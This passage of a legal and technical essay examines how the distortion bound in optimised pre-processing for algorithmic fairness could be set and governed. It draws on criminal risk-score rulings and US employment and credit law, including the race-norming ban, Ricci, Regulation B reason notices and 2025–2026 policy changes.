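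Someone still has to select the panel, define the communities, decide which facts the profile cards show and choose which pairs deserve protection. Shah's rules protect people only from unequal treatment within their own community, so a model that gave everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a score of 1 would comply. Shah accepts that adding rules across communities, or reconciling conflicting standards, is a normative choice. The calculated adjustment also covers only a fixed pool of people, so applying it to newcomers requires further assumptions.

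Shah's numbers can't serve as values of c, because they limit the difference between two people's scores, whereas c limits the difference between a person's record and its altered copy. But the same method of asking could be used to choose c. A panel could compare a defendant's record with a possible replacement and say whether a court may assess the person using the replacement. Their answers would sort changes into acceptable and unacceptable, and c would be the highest acceptable probability of an unacceptable change. Researchers could ask the panel for that probability directly in a second question. Such a study could be fairly small, since the cost table for the reoffending records needed only five judgements.

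A panel would also have to decide whether favourable errors, such as erasing a real offence, count as distortion. Outsiders can also be involved without a panel when the parties to a dispute negotiate a tolerance, as they did over Meta's housing advertisements.

### Separating the people who set, apply and use the transformation

The organisation that profits from the model may not be the right one to choose the distortion bound, whatever method it uses. In *Provably Fair Representations*, McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2018) propose dividing the work among three parties. For loans, a credit bureau could be the data producer, which transforms the applicants' features. A bank would be the data user, which trains a model on the transformed features and its own lending records. A government authority would be the data regulator, which oversees the fair use of the data.

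The bank never receives the protected attribute as a separate item. The credit bureau gives the regulator guarantees about group and individual fairness, and gives the bank guarantees about how useful the transformed data remain. These include a bound on the "cost of mistrust", the accuracy the bank loses compared with a trusted bank with full access to the attribute. McNamara and colleagues argue that dividing the roles makes the process more transparent even if one organisation performs them all.

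The guarantee on group fairness has to hold for any model, because a bank could otherwise make a transformation look fair by testing it with a weak one. McNamara and colleagues derive it from how well anyone could guess an applicant's group from the transformed features:

largest possible gap in approval rates = 1 − 2 × (lowest possible error rate in guessing the group, averaged over both groups)

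If the best possible guesser is still wrong 45% of the time, the approval gap can't exceed 10 percentage points, whatever model or cut-off the bank uses. The tolerance ε doesn't limit the gap in this way. In the lending example, the altered data met the four-fifths rule, but the model approved nobody in group B.

This division would change who is accountable for c but would not supply its value. The regulator could set the cost table and the bound, perhaps after consulting a panel, and the credit bureau could apply them. The bank could then no longer relax the bound whenever accuracy fell. McNamara and colleagues want to improve group fairness without reducing individual fairness too much, and they measure the reduction, but the regulator would have to decide how much is too much.

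McNamara and colleagues also object that optimised pre-processing, as Calmon and colleagues designed it, alters the outcomes as well as the features. A bank that wants to predict real repayments has no incentive to predict outcomes that somebody else has altered, so McNamara and colleagues transform only the features. The lender in the worked example altered only the outcomes, so under their scheme it would have no changes for its bound to limit.

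## The objection that altered records undermine the rule of law

In *On the Fairness of Fake Data in Legal AI* (2020), Boswell, a lawyer, and Prakash, a computer scientist, argue against deciding legal matters with models trained on past cases whose facts or results someone has changed. Reviewers had asked in 2017 for guidelines on setting the distortion measure, and Boswell and Prakash object to the lack of guidelines on legal grounds. They write that an implementer could "arbitrarily set the value without any legal oversight", and that a careless choice of c could greatly affect the outcomes of cases.

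### Plato's case

Their example is an invented person, Plato, who belongs to a protected class and whose case depends on the number of previous convictions. A model trained on the original data would compare Plato with past cases that had similar numbers of convictions. Optimised pre-processing replaces those cases with randomly altered ones, so the result may depend on convictions that never happened. In a second example, about the older relabelling method called massaging, Plato is not in a protected class. Similar past cases had ended favourably, but massaging changes those outcomes to unfavourable ones, and Plato loses as a result.

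Boswell and Prakash give no numbers, but the 2017 reoffending experiment provides some. Its cost table assigned a cost of 1 to moving a record to an adjacent category of prior crimes. Suppose Plato has no prior crimes, and the past records include 100 people with none, of whom 30 reoffended, and 100 people with one to three, of whom 50 reoffended. The rule can move the records of some of those 50 reoffenders into Plato's category.

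| c | Reoffenders the rule may move | Reoffending rate in Plato's category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 44% |

If the court's tool labels everyone above 40% as high-risk, Plato gets that label only with the loosest bound, even though nobody has altered Plato's own record. The optimisation wouldn't necessarily produce this rule, but the bound permits it. In the 2017 preprint, changes to other people's features similarly raised the recorded reoffending rate in one group of white men. So Boswell and Prakash are right that the value of c can change the result of a case.

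They are less careful about what c controls. They write that any value above zero permits small changes to the data, which suggests that zero would prevent them. But the cost table, δ, determines which changes count, and in the income experiment several changes had a cost of zero. A law that capped c but ignored δ would therefore restrict very little.

### The four steps of the argument

Boswell and Prakash build on A. V. Dicey's account of the rule of law, a set of principles about how governments should govern. They call their critique rudimentary, and explain that changing decided cases outside the courts seemed too absurd an idea to have needed a theory. The argument runs roughly as follows:

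1. Once a court has decided a case, only an appeal may change the decision.
2. People must be able to know the law and understand the case they have to meet, which is difficult if someone alters earlier decisions at random.
3. Those who alter the data in effect make rules. They do so in a technical language that the public can't read, and without the scrutiny that lawmakers face.
4. The altered cases disappear into the model. Nobody can tell whether a result turned on them, so precedent drifts in small steps that nobody notices.

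Published replies to the paper are hard to find, so each step of its argument has to be tested against the technique, court rulings on risk scores and related research.

### Training records and precedents

Altering a training record does not reverse a judgment. The original record stays in the court's files, the parties keep whatever they won, and lawyers can still cite the case. A precedent also includes the court's reasoning, which a row of data with an age category and a number of prior crimes does not contain. In the reoffending data, the outcome is not a court's decision.

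The objection is stronger if a model replaces the judge. Only the training data would then keep Plato's result consistent with earlier results, so the data would partly serve as precedent. Boswell and Prakash make this part of their argument conditional on courts relying heavily on AI. But unaltered data would be a poor substitute for precedent too, because a model gives a wrongly decided case as much weight as a sound one. Someone would have to remove or correct the decisions that higher courts had overturned, which would also alter the data.

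Leaving the records unaltered is also a choice. Sargeant and Magnusson's *Bias in Legal Data for Generative AI* surveys several types of bias in case-law data. Boswell and Prakash themselves describe how predictive policing finds more crime wherever the police already look, and how police in Los Angeles added a point to a person's profile for every police contact. A criminal history built up in this way may accurately record the actions of police and courts without being a neutral measure of the person's conduct.

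Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components*, separate the objectionable parts of the process that generated the data from the neutral parts, a more useful distinction than the one between real and fake data. They warn that a correction can inadvertently change the neutral parts, which they call "disguised procedural unfairness". By that standard, reducing an arrest count that heavy policing had inflated might be legitimate, but changing a defendant's age to make the group totals balance would not be. Optimised pre-processing makes this distinction only if the implementer writes it into the cost table.

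### Detecting the effect on one person

Boswell and Prakash say it would be nearly impossible to know whether a result depended on repaired or original data. This is wrong if the agency has kept the original records, because it can train one model on each version and run Plato's case through both. Since the alteration is random, the agency should repeat the test with many different seeds. If Plato is low-risk under the original data and high-risk in 70 of 100 altered versions, the alteration matters a great deal. The test won't identify one past case as the cause, but that usually isn't possible with unaltered data either.

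Only someone with the data and the settings can run the test, and Plato lacks that access. So the fourth step is better understood as a complaint about secrecy.

Drift in the law would also require a feedback loop in which judges follow the model, their decisions enter the next training set, and someone alters that set too. This could happen, though Boswell and Prakash offer no evidence that it has. If the records were left unaltered, the same loop would carry forward their biases, as Boswell and Prakash's policing example shows.

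### What courts have let defendants check

The leading American ruling on risk scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS, the commercial score at the centre of the ProPublica investigation, rated him high-risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned this when ruling out probation. The developer, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret, so Loomis argued that he couldn't check whether the score was accurate.

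The court agreed that defendants have a due process right to be sentenced on accurate information, but found no violation. Loomis could see his scores and argue against them. He could also verify the answers to the 21 questions listed in the report, including the number of times he had been arrested.

In practice, then, the right covered facts about Loomis and not the data or method behind the score. A defence expert had testified that the court didn't even know whether COMPAS compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judges responded by requiring warnings, not disclosure. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must now caution that:

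- the developer keeps the weights secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have asked whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher-risk
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment
- it was designed for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

The ruling also bars judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Loomis lost partly because the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

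By this reasoning, a court would probably respond to a defendant's request for the altered training data and the value of c by adding another warning, not by ordering disclosure. Two of the judges saw weaknesses in this position. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that courts may consider a score but not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem, and criticised its refusal to accept a brief from Northpointe. Citron objected in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing* that Loomis had notice of the score but not of how Northpointe produced it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

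A defendant has a stronger claim where the law makes the score decisive. In *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), a statute allowed a stricter form of probation only for people whom a standard questionnaire rated as at least moderate-risk. The trial judge let Walls's lawyer see only the cover page. The Kansas Court of Appeals vacated the sentence and held that due process required access to the questions, the answers and the score for each item. But the court excluded proprietary material, which Walls hadn't requested, and its opinion is unpublished.

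In other settings, people may have no legal claim over inaccurate records. The Sixth Circuit's *Thomas, et al. v. Montgomery, et al* (2025) concerned a computer test that Tennessee's parole board uses. The complaint alleged that Carvin Thomas's results falsely reported that he had been confined to a mental asylum and had recently become addicted to drugs, and that Terrell Lawrence's rating went from low to high, back to low and then to moderate. The judges had to assume these allegations were true, but still dismissed the case because Tennessee law leaves parole to the board's discretion, so prisoners have no protected interest in it and due process doesn't apply. The prisoners asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, and the state opposed their request in the Tennessee Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* (2026).

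None of these courts considered altered training data. But if a prisoner in Tennessee has no due process claim over false information about himself, he surely has none over altered data about other people.

### When the defendant's own record is altered

Boswell and Prakash define pre-processing as changing the training data, so they miss the stronger objection to the method they criticise. In its original form, the method also alters the features of each person the model scores. A court could therefore assess a defendant using an altered criminal history.

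The Wisconsin ruling helps the defendant here. Washington (2017), in *How to Argue with an Algorithm*, reads it as resting on two facts, that the court disclosed the assessment and that Loomis could challenge the prediction by verifying it. If the report lists Plato's true answers, Plato can confirm every one of them and still get a score based on different answers. If it lists the altered answers, Plato can point out the errors, and correcting them undoes the alteration.

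The ruling also offers little support for using race in this way. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted COMPAS's use of gender because it made the predictions more accurate, and Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim. Optimised pre-processing uses race to set the chances that a defendant's record will be altered, and in the 2017 tests it lowered accuracy measured against the original outcomes.

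A recent Arizona case suggests that telling the judge about the alteration might not be enough. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, summarises *State v. Horcasitas*, in which a victim's family showed the sentencing judge an AI-generated video of the dead man forgiving his killer. The state's court of appeals allowed the genuine footage in the video but vacated the sentence because the video presented statements his sister had imagined as his own, even though everyone knew it was artificial. A risk score is very different from a video that moves a judge to praise it, but an altered criminal record also attributes an invention to a real person, and a score can hide that invention better than a video can.

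A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is accurate, up to date and complete. In *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that this duty covers the results of risk assessment tools, so the service had to show that the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners like Ewert. The dissenting judge thought "information" meant only facts about the person, such as whether he had been in a fight. Deliberately altering someone's criminal history before scoring it would be hard to defend on either reading. But the court rejected Ewert's constitutional arguments, and its declaration did not overturn any decision about him.

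An agency could avoid most of these problems by altering only the training data and scoring defendants on their real records. But the method would no longer guarantee its limit on gaps between groups, because a model trained on altered features would be applied to real ones.

### Penalties in training and corrections to results

Boswell and Prakash prefer methods that leave the data unchanged. In-processing changes how the model learns, and post-processing changes its results. Someone has to choose the settings for both.

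| Method | What someone has to choose | What the person judged could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised pre-processing | Cost table, c and ε | Whether the agency altered their own record; the effect of other altered records only by retraining |
| Penalty during training | Weight of the penalty | That their record is unaltered; the effect of the penalty only by retraining |
| Correction near the cut-off | Width of the band around the cut-off | The original result, the corrected one and the reason for the difference |
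| Correction when models disagree | Which models to include, and how many | Each model's result and the reason for the final one |

The penalty works by changing what the model tries to minimise during training:

prediction error + η × dependence of the predictions on the protected attribute

At η = 0 this is ordinary training, and a larger η gives up more accuracy to reduce the dependence. Boswell and Prakash like that the formula makes the trade-off explicit. It is explicit to the developer, but a defendant who learns that η was 5 knows no more than one who learns that c was 0.5, because the effect of η depends on how the developer measured the two terms.

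They also recommend adversarial training, in which one network predicts the outcome and another predicts the protected attribute from the same internal layer. Training then makes the attribute harder to predict from that layer. This method can be as arbitrary for individuals as altering data. In tests by Krco and colleagues, who was affected depended largely on the training run.

Corrections near the cut-off are much easier to explain. Suppose a licensing agency accepts scores above 0.5 and corrects those between 0.45 and 0.55. An applicant from the disadvantaged group with 0.47 gets the licence, and one from the other group with 0.53 doesn't. If the agency widens the band to 0.40–0.60, the correction also changes the outcome for a disadvantaged applicant with 0.42 and an applicant from the other group with 0.58. The width is no less arbitrary than c, but the agency can tell each applicant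 exactly what the correction did, and anyone with the results can count how many people it affected.

That openness has a drawback, because the refused applicant can see that belonging to the other group would have changed the result. Optimised pre-processing also uses group membership, but less visibly, and this lower visibility is a poor reason for an agency to prefer it.

Boswell and Prakash prefer methods that correct results because these don't modify data and so, they argue, don't add to the drift in precedent. This is unconvincing, because judges who come to follow a model follow its results, and a corrected result influences them as much as one that came from altered records. The better argument for correcting results is that the person judged can see what happened.

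### Whether their safeguards would fix the bound

Boswell and Prakash would confine AI to small civil claims and to granting benefits such as licences and visas. This would keep it out of sentencing. Even for the permitted uses, they want express legislation after public consultation, the consent of the person concerned and human review of every negative result.

In this review, a positive answer from the AI stands. If the answer is negative, the case goes back into the pool that humans decide, and the reviewer doesn't know that the AI has already refused it, so they can't defer to its decision. Wisconsin's written warnings leave that risk in place, because the judge reads them alongside the score. EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) quotes Citron's warning that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect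 a malfunction.

But the reviewer can still guess whether the AI refused a case. Suppose an agency has 1,000 cases, sends 600 to the AI, and the AI refuses 40% of them. Humans then decide 640 cases, of which 240, or 37.5%, are AI refusals. If the agency sends 900 cases to the AI, humans decide 460, of which 360, or 78%, are AI refusals, so a reviewer could safely assume that the AI had refused most of them. Boswell and Prakash recognise that the agency has to limit the AI's share of cases. It can't leave this to consent, because almost everyone can be expected to consent when doing so gives them a chance of quick approval and, failing that, the same human decision as someone who doesn't consent.

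The review would protect Plato from the worst effect of a badly chosen c, as long as the reviewer sees the original record. It would not determine what c should be. The bound would still affect who gets automatic approval and who has to wait, and nobody would review the approvals. Consent doesn't determine c either, because applicants who agree to a decision by AI have not agreed to a particular bound, and few could judge one if the agency disclosed it.

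Only legislation could fix c, and only if it were detailed. The Kansas law in Walls's case attached consequences to risk levels, and a court rule named the questionnaire that would determine them. A statute on altered data could similarly authorise the method and leave the numbers to a supplier. To close the gap that Boswell and Prakash found, it would have to set the cost table and the bound together, or name a public body to set them and publish its reasons. Legislators could do this without understanding the optimisation, but they would have to decide questions such as how much worse it is to add an offence to someone's record than to erase one. A legislature is better placed to decide this than a software developer.

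## United States employment and credit law: what limits the alteration of data

In 1991 Congress banned employers from altering the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, after a federal job-placement programme had adjusted scores by race for about a decade. The ban amounts to a distortion bound of zero for the alterations it covers. Credit law implies much the same limit for changes to an applicant's own record. Disparate-impact law can raise the bound, and several other rules set no numerical limit.

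### Score adjustment and the 1991 ban

The General Aptitude Test Battery was a set of tests that state employment offices used when referring job seekers to employers. From 1981 the Labor Department encouraged the offices to report each person's percentile within their own group (black, Hispanic or other) instead of a raw score. Suppose two people both score 300, one from a group that averages 270 and one from a group that averages 310, each with a standard deviation of 30. The first is at the 84th percentile of their group and the second at the 37th. An employer who saw only the percentiles would strongly prefer the first.

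This practice, known as race-norming, let employers keep using tests without excluding most minority applicants. Gottfredson opposed it in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* but explained its appeal. She argued that valid tests often guarantee a racial disparity as long as groups differ in job-related skills, so employers can often avoid disparate impact only through unlawful disparate treatment. Her premise about skills is contested, but an employer with a valid test and unequal pass rates faces this dilemma.

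A provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 42* (2011) forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results of" employment-related tests on any of the five listed grounds. It has no exception for small adjustments or good motives. Age isn't on the list, so the provision would not cover a repair by age like the one in the German credit tutorial, though other laws might.

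The repair method of Feldman and colleagues closely resembles race-norming, because it gives a man and a woman the same score if they hold the same percentile within their own groups. An employer that applied it to a hiring test would be adjusting scores by sex, which the law prohibits. Partial repair would break the same rule, because it still adjusts the scores, though by less. The repair level λ therefore has to be zero for employment tests.

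### Three designs under the ban

**Altered applicant features.** Suppose a black job applicant and a white job applicant both score 68 on a test with a pass mark of 70. The employer's rule raises 68 to 72 with a probability of 0.3 if the applicant is black and never if the applicant is white. The bound c is 0.3 for everyone, but that is no defence, because the employer is still altering test results by race.

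To comply, the employer would need at least this extra constraint for every test result x and every pair of groups:

p(X̂ = x̂ | D = d₁, X = x) = p(X̂ = x̂ | D = d₂, X = x)

Setting every distortion cap c to zero doesn't guarantee that test results won't be altered by race. In the 2017 income experiment, some changes counted as zero distortion, so the rule could still have made those changes by race. The simplest safe setting is to leave test results unchanged for everybody.

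Even an alteration that is the same for everyone may break the law if the employer chose it for its racial effect. In *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago* (2001), a federal appeals court allowed the city to group similar exam scores into bands, a common way of removing meaningless differences. But Judge Posner wrote that banding would be forbidden race-norming if the city had adopted it to make lower black scores look higher. An implementer who sorts scores into categories for optimised pre-processing should therefore have a non-racial reason for the width of the categories.

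With the 2017 bounds of 0.4 for African-American people and 0.3 for white people, and a penalty of 1 for moving up a band, the employer could pass up to 40 of every 100 black applicants who scored 68, but only 30 of every 100 white applicants with that score. Unequal bounds have a coherent mathematical basis, because only one group's records may need to change. But an employer that gave this reason in court would be admitting that it set the limit by race. A claimant could prove this from the two numbers in the settings file, without statistics.

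An employer can edit only the past records used to train its model and score new applicants on their real results. The ban applies to the selection or referral of applicants, and the employer isn't selecting the people in the old records. If the model also ignores race, two applicants with the same record get the same score. This design probably falls outside the wording of the ban.

Altering the data becomes much riskier if the model uses race. Two applicants with identical results could then get different scores, which is hard to distinguish from using different cut-offs for each race. It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a "test". A court might treat the model's own score as a test result, particularly if the employer sets a pass mark for it.

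In addition to the test-score ban, Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, prohibits ordinary disparate treatment. The next subsection of the statute makes an employment practice unlawful if race was a motivating factor in it. An employer that relabelled past rejections by race to change who gets hired would have to explain why race was not a motivating factor.

### New Haven's firefighters

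In 2003 the city of New Haven gave promotion exams to 118 firefighters. On the captain exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of black and Hispanic candidates. No black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion to captain or lieutenant. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. A group of mostly white firefighters who had done well then sued. Feldman and colleagues later used results from this exam to test their repair method.

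The Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). It held that an employer may take a race-based action to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The majority accepted that the pass rates fell well below the four-fifths threshold, but said this alone was not enough. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative.

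This weakens the main argument for a particular value of c. An implementer can set ε at 0.25 because of the four-fifths rule and calculate the smallest c that meets that limit. But if failing the four-fifths rule doesn't justify discarding a test, it is unlikely to justify altering records by race. The implementer would need evidence about the selection practice itself, which the optimisation doesn't provide.

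The city's lawyers argued that changing the weights of the written and oral parts of the exam from 60/40 to 30/70 would have been a less discriminatory alternative. The majority replied that changing the formula after the fact to reach a better racial result could have violated the 1991 ban. It also reasoned that if an employer can't rescore a test by race, it certainly can't discard the whole test to reach a better racial result without strong evidence.

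However, the majority allowed employers to consider, before a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. The timing of a change in c therefore matters. An employer that compares several bounds on old data and fixes one before recruitment starts can reasonably argue that it was designing a procedure. If it scores the real applicants, dislikes the racial breakdown and runs the program again with a looser bound, it is doing much the same as New Haven did. A court could rely on a dated record of when the employer chose c to decide which description fits.

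### What the Harvard ruling may add

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Supreme Court objected that the universities' goals were too vague to measure, that race counted against some applicants, and that the programmes relied on stereotypes and had no end point. The case concerned the Constitution and a statute covering organisations that receive federal funds, so it doesn't directly govern private employers, but Justice Gorsuch noted in a concurrence that the funding statute and Title VII use essentially the same words.

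Optimised pre-processing would do better than Harvard on the first objection, since ε and c are exact numbers, but worse on the others. The court described admissions as zero-sum, and hiring for a fixed number of jobs is also zero-sum. Raising one applicant's record by race therefore takes the job from somebody else, even if nobody's record gets worse. The method also has no end date unless the implementer adds one. A public employer would have to show that its values of c were narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose, and penalties chosen "for demonstration purposes" would not help it do so.

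A white applicant who lost a job because data were altered for fairness would have to meet the same standard of proof as any other applicant. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the standard is the same for members of majority and minority groups.

### Is race-aware design disparate treatment?

Legal scholars disagreed about how the law should treat race-aware algorithms before the Harvard ruling, and the ruling didn't settle the question. Jason Bent argued in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) that race-aware design should often be lawful, even under *Ricci* and the 1991 ban. He relied partly on older decisions that allow employers to adopt affirmative action voluntarily. Pauline Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), objected to treating all such design as affirmative action. She argued that many steps that take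 race into account only remove a bias the developer would otherwise build in, so they favour no one and need no justification as affirmative action.

Deborah Hellman argued more narrowly in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that using race to decide which other features to rely on need not amount to disparate treatment. A developer might use race this way after finding that a feature such as housing stability predicts well for one race and badly for another.

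Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang were more worried, warning in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) that many fairness methods resemble the racial points and quotas that courts had already struck down in university admissions. They suggested following the cases on government contracts, where courts have sometimes accepted racial remedies that match evidence of specific past discrimination. In *Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods* (2023), a position paper by computer scientists, Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu also warned that these methods can cause unlawful positive discrimination, and noted that researchers rarely discuss this.

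The scholars disagree partly because they have different designs in mind. Kim's argument applies to correcting past decisions that were themselves discriminatory, and is hard to extend to changing a new applicant's real test score by race. Hellman's argument is about how a model uses a record, whereas optimised pre-processing changes the record. Altering only the training data and using a race-blind model therefore has the best chance of being lawful under any of these views, and the original method has the worst.

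Ho and Xiang's suggestion also provides a way to choose how many labels to change. Suppose an investigation of the lender's 60 refusals in group B found 8 applicants whom staff would have approved had they been in group A. Relabelling those 8 records would correct known errors, and the lender could use the files to defend the number. The bound of 2/15 from the worked example also leads to 8 changes, but that number is derived from a target ratio and the records are picked at random. A lender with evidence about particular decisions should correct those decisions rather than use the random rule.

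### Credit and the protected attribute

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating in any part of a credit transaction because of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people whose income comes from public assistance. A statistically sound scoring system may still use age, as long as it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them.

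Optimised pre-processing requires a new applicant's protected attribute, such as race or sex, to draw an altered record for that applicant. Most lenders don't have this information because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally prohibits them from asking for it. Mortgage lenders collect it for monitoring under one of the exceptions, but a lender that used it to alter applicants' records would be treating them differently on a prohibited basis.

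Regulation B has long made an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which could deliberately serve a disadvantaged group under a written plan. According to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, the 2026 changes to the regulation prohibit or restrict targeting such programmes by characteristics such as race, sex or religion. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) describes this as practically eliminating for-profit programmes for historically underserved populations. A lender that wants to alter applicants' features openly by race has therefore lost the most obvious legal basis for doing so.

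### Which reason would be true?

A lender that refuses an applicant must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B and its official commentary, the reasons must be the principal ones and must describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

Suppose a lender requires 100 points to approve a loan. A middle-band income earns 35 points and a low-band income earns 20. An applicant with a middle-band income and 70 points from everything else has 105 points, so the lender should approve. But the random rule moves the applicant's income to the low band before scoring, so the total falls to 90 and the lender refuses.

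| Reason on the notice | True of the applicant? | Did it cause the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient income | No | Only in its altered form |
| Short credit history, the applicant's weakest real feature | Yes | No |
| The lender lowered the recorded income before scoring | Yes | Yes |

Only the third reason accurately explains the decision. The first reflects the income figure the model used, but the applicant's real income was sufficient. The second is true but would lead the applicant to fix something that did not affect the decision. No lender would want to give the third, especially if the probability of the change depended on the applicant's race or sex, because the notice would then be evidence of discrimination.

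A favourable alteration can also make the notice misleading. An applicant might have 20 points for a low-band income and 60 from everything else, for a true total of 80. The rule moves the income to the middle band and raises the total to 95, which is still too low for approval. One accepted method of finding the principal reasons for a refusal is to list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who just passed. If those people average 35 points for income, the altered record shows no shortfall in income, so the notice omits it. The applicant's real shortfall in income is 15 points, which may be their largest. They might spend a year improving something else, then be refused again because the next random draw does not alter their income.

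A smaller c reduces the number of such notices, but each one sent is still false. If the rule lowers the income of 5% of applicants like the first one, a lender with 10,000 such applicants sends about 500 notices with false reasons. The lender must give each applicant true reasons, so a limit on average distortion isn't enough, and the only safe bound for features that can affect a refusal is zero.

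Altering only the training data avoids this problem. The lender scores the applicant's real income and can truthfully name it as the reason. The altered records may have changed how many points income is worth, but the lender only has to identify the factors, not explain how it arrived at their weights. Waller and colleagues object more generally that bias mitigation adds another layer of automation that needs explaining, but the duty to give reasons doesn't cover that layer if the lender uses it only in training.

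Two other federal rules require accurate data about applicants. A mortgage lender must assess in good faith whether the borrower can repay, using income it has verified, so it can't rely on an income that a randomized rule has raised. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to ensure the "maximum possible accuracy" of their reports. This is a serious obstacle to the arrangement McNamara and colleagues propose, in which a credit bureau transforms applicants' features before a bank sees them. The bureau would be deliberately supplying inaccurate information unless it clearly labelled the features as transformed.

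### A looser bound as a less discriminatory alternative

Disparate-impact law can give organisations a reason to raise c, because a claimant can win by showing that the organisation refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Lenders and employers can look for such alternatives in advance by training many models with different features or settings and comparing their accuracy and the gaps between groups. The employment guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations include a section on considering suitable alternative procedures.

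In the worked lending example, the model approved 60 of group A's applicants and none of group B's at c = 2/15. At c = 0.4, it could also approve the 40 high savers in B, if the solver broke the tie in their favour. The lender had originally approved 20 of those 40 and refused 20, so approving all of them matches its past decisions as often as refusing all of them. Both models agree with the lender on 130 of 200 applicants, so the looser bound would close two thirds of the gap in approvals between the groups without reducing accuracy.

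But the rule behind that model relabels records by group, and the model uses group membership. A court could not easily require a lender to adopt an alternative that is itself disparate treatment. The *Ricci* majority made a similar point about reweighting the exam. The lender could also use a much simpler model that ignores the group, uses the unaltered data and makes the same 100 approvals. A claimant would point to that model, for which c is zero.

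A looser distortion bound, c, can count as a less discriminatory alternative only where the law already permits the alteration, most plausibly in training data for a race-blind model. Even there, the statutes don't specify how much accuracy an organisation must give up. A lender with records of actual repayments should use them to compare accuracy, since agreement with its own past decisions is weak evidence of its business needs.

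Testing different distortion bounds also creates evidence. If a lender tests bounds from 0.1 to 0.5 and keeps the results, a claimant may obtain them and ask why it rejected a setting with a smaller gap. A lender that never runs such tests has fewer records to disclose, but also less evidence to use in its defence. Testing therefore puts the more careful organisation at a disadvantage, unless courts or regulators give it some credit for the effort.

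### Federal policy turns against disparate impact

President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed federal agencies to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible and give its enforcement low priority. The liability remains in Title VII, where Congress wrote it in 1991, because an executive order can't repeal a statute. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close most pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. Workers can still sue, but they have to pay for the investigation themselves.

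Credit law changed more. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published amendments to Regulation B, effective from 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains that they remove every reference to the "effects test", the regulation's term for disparate impact. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the bureau now reads the statutory words "on the basis of" as excluding the effects of an action. The bureau has taken that position for the first time in almost fifty years, and Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that it did so despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

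Greenberg Traurig cautions that courts may not agree. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact, and since 2024 judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Applicants generally have five years to sue under ECOA, so a court could judge a 2027 loan decision when a different regulator and regulation are in place. In 2015 the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages.

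The amendments also weaken a possible defence of altered data. Under *Ricci*, an employer can justify a race-based step with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A lender making the same argument would need strong evidence of a kind of liability that its federal regulator now says doesn't exist. The amendments didn't change the duty to give accurate reasons for refusing credit.

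### Colorado and "truthful outputs"

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI systems in 2024. It would have required users of such systems to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. In *Executive Order 14365* (White House, December 2025), President Trump complained that this law might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid differences between protected groups. He ordered the Commerce Department to identify state laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law overrides them.

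The complaint describes optimised pre-processing fairly well, but how strong it is depends on what the outcome Y represents. In the reoffending data, Y records something a person did, and a model trained on the preprint's altered records would underestimate reoffending. In the lending example, Y is the lender's own decision. If that decision was discriminatory, reproducing it accurately doesn't make the model's output true. A lender can largely avoid the dispute by predicting repayment and leaving that outcome unaltered.

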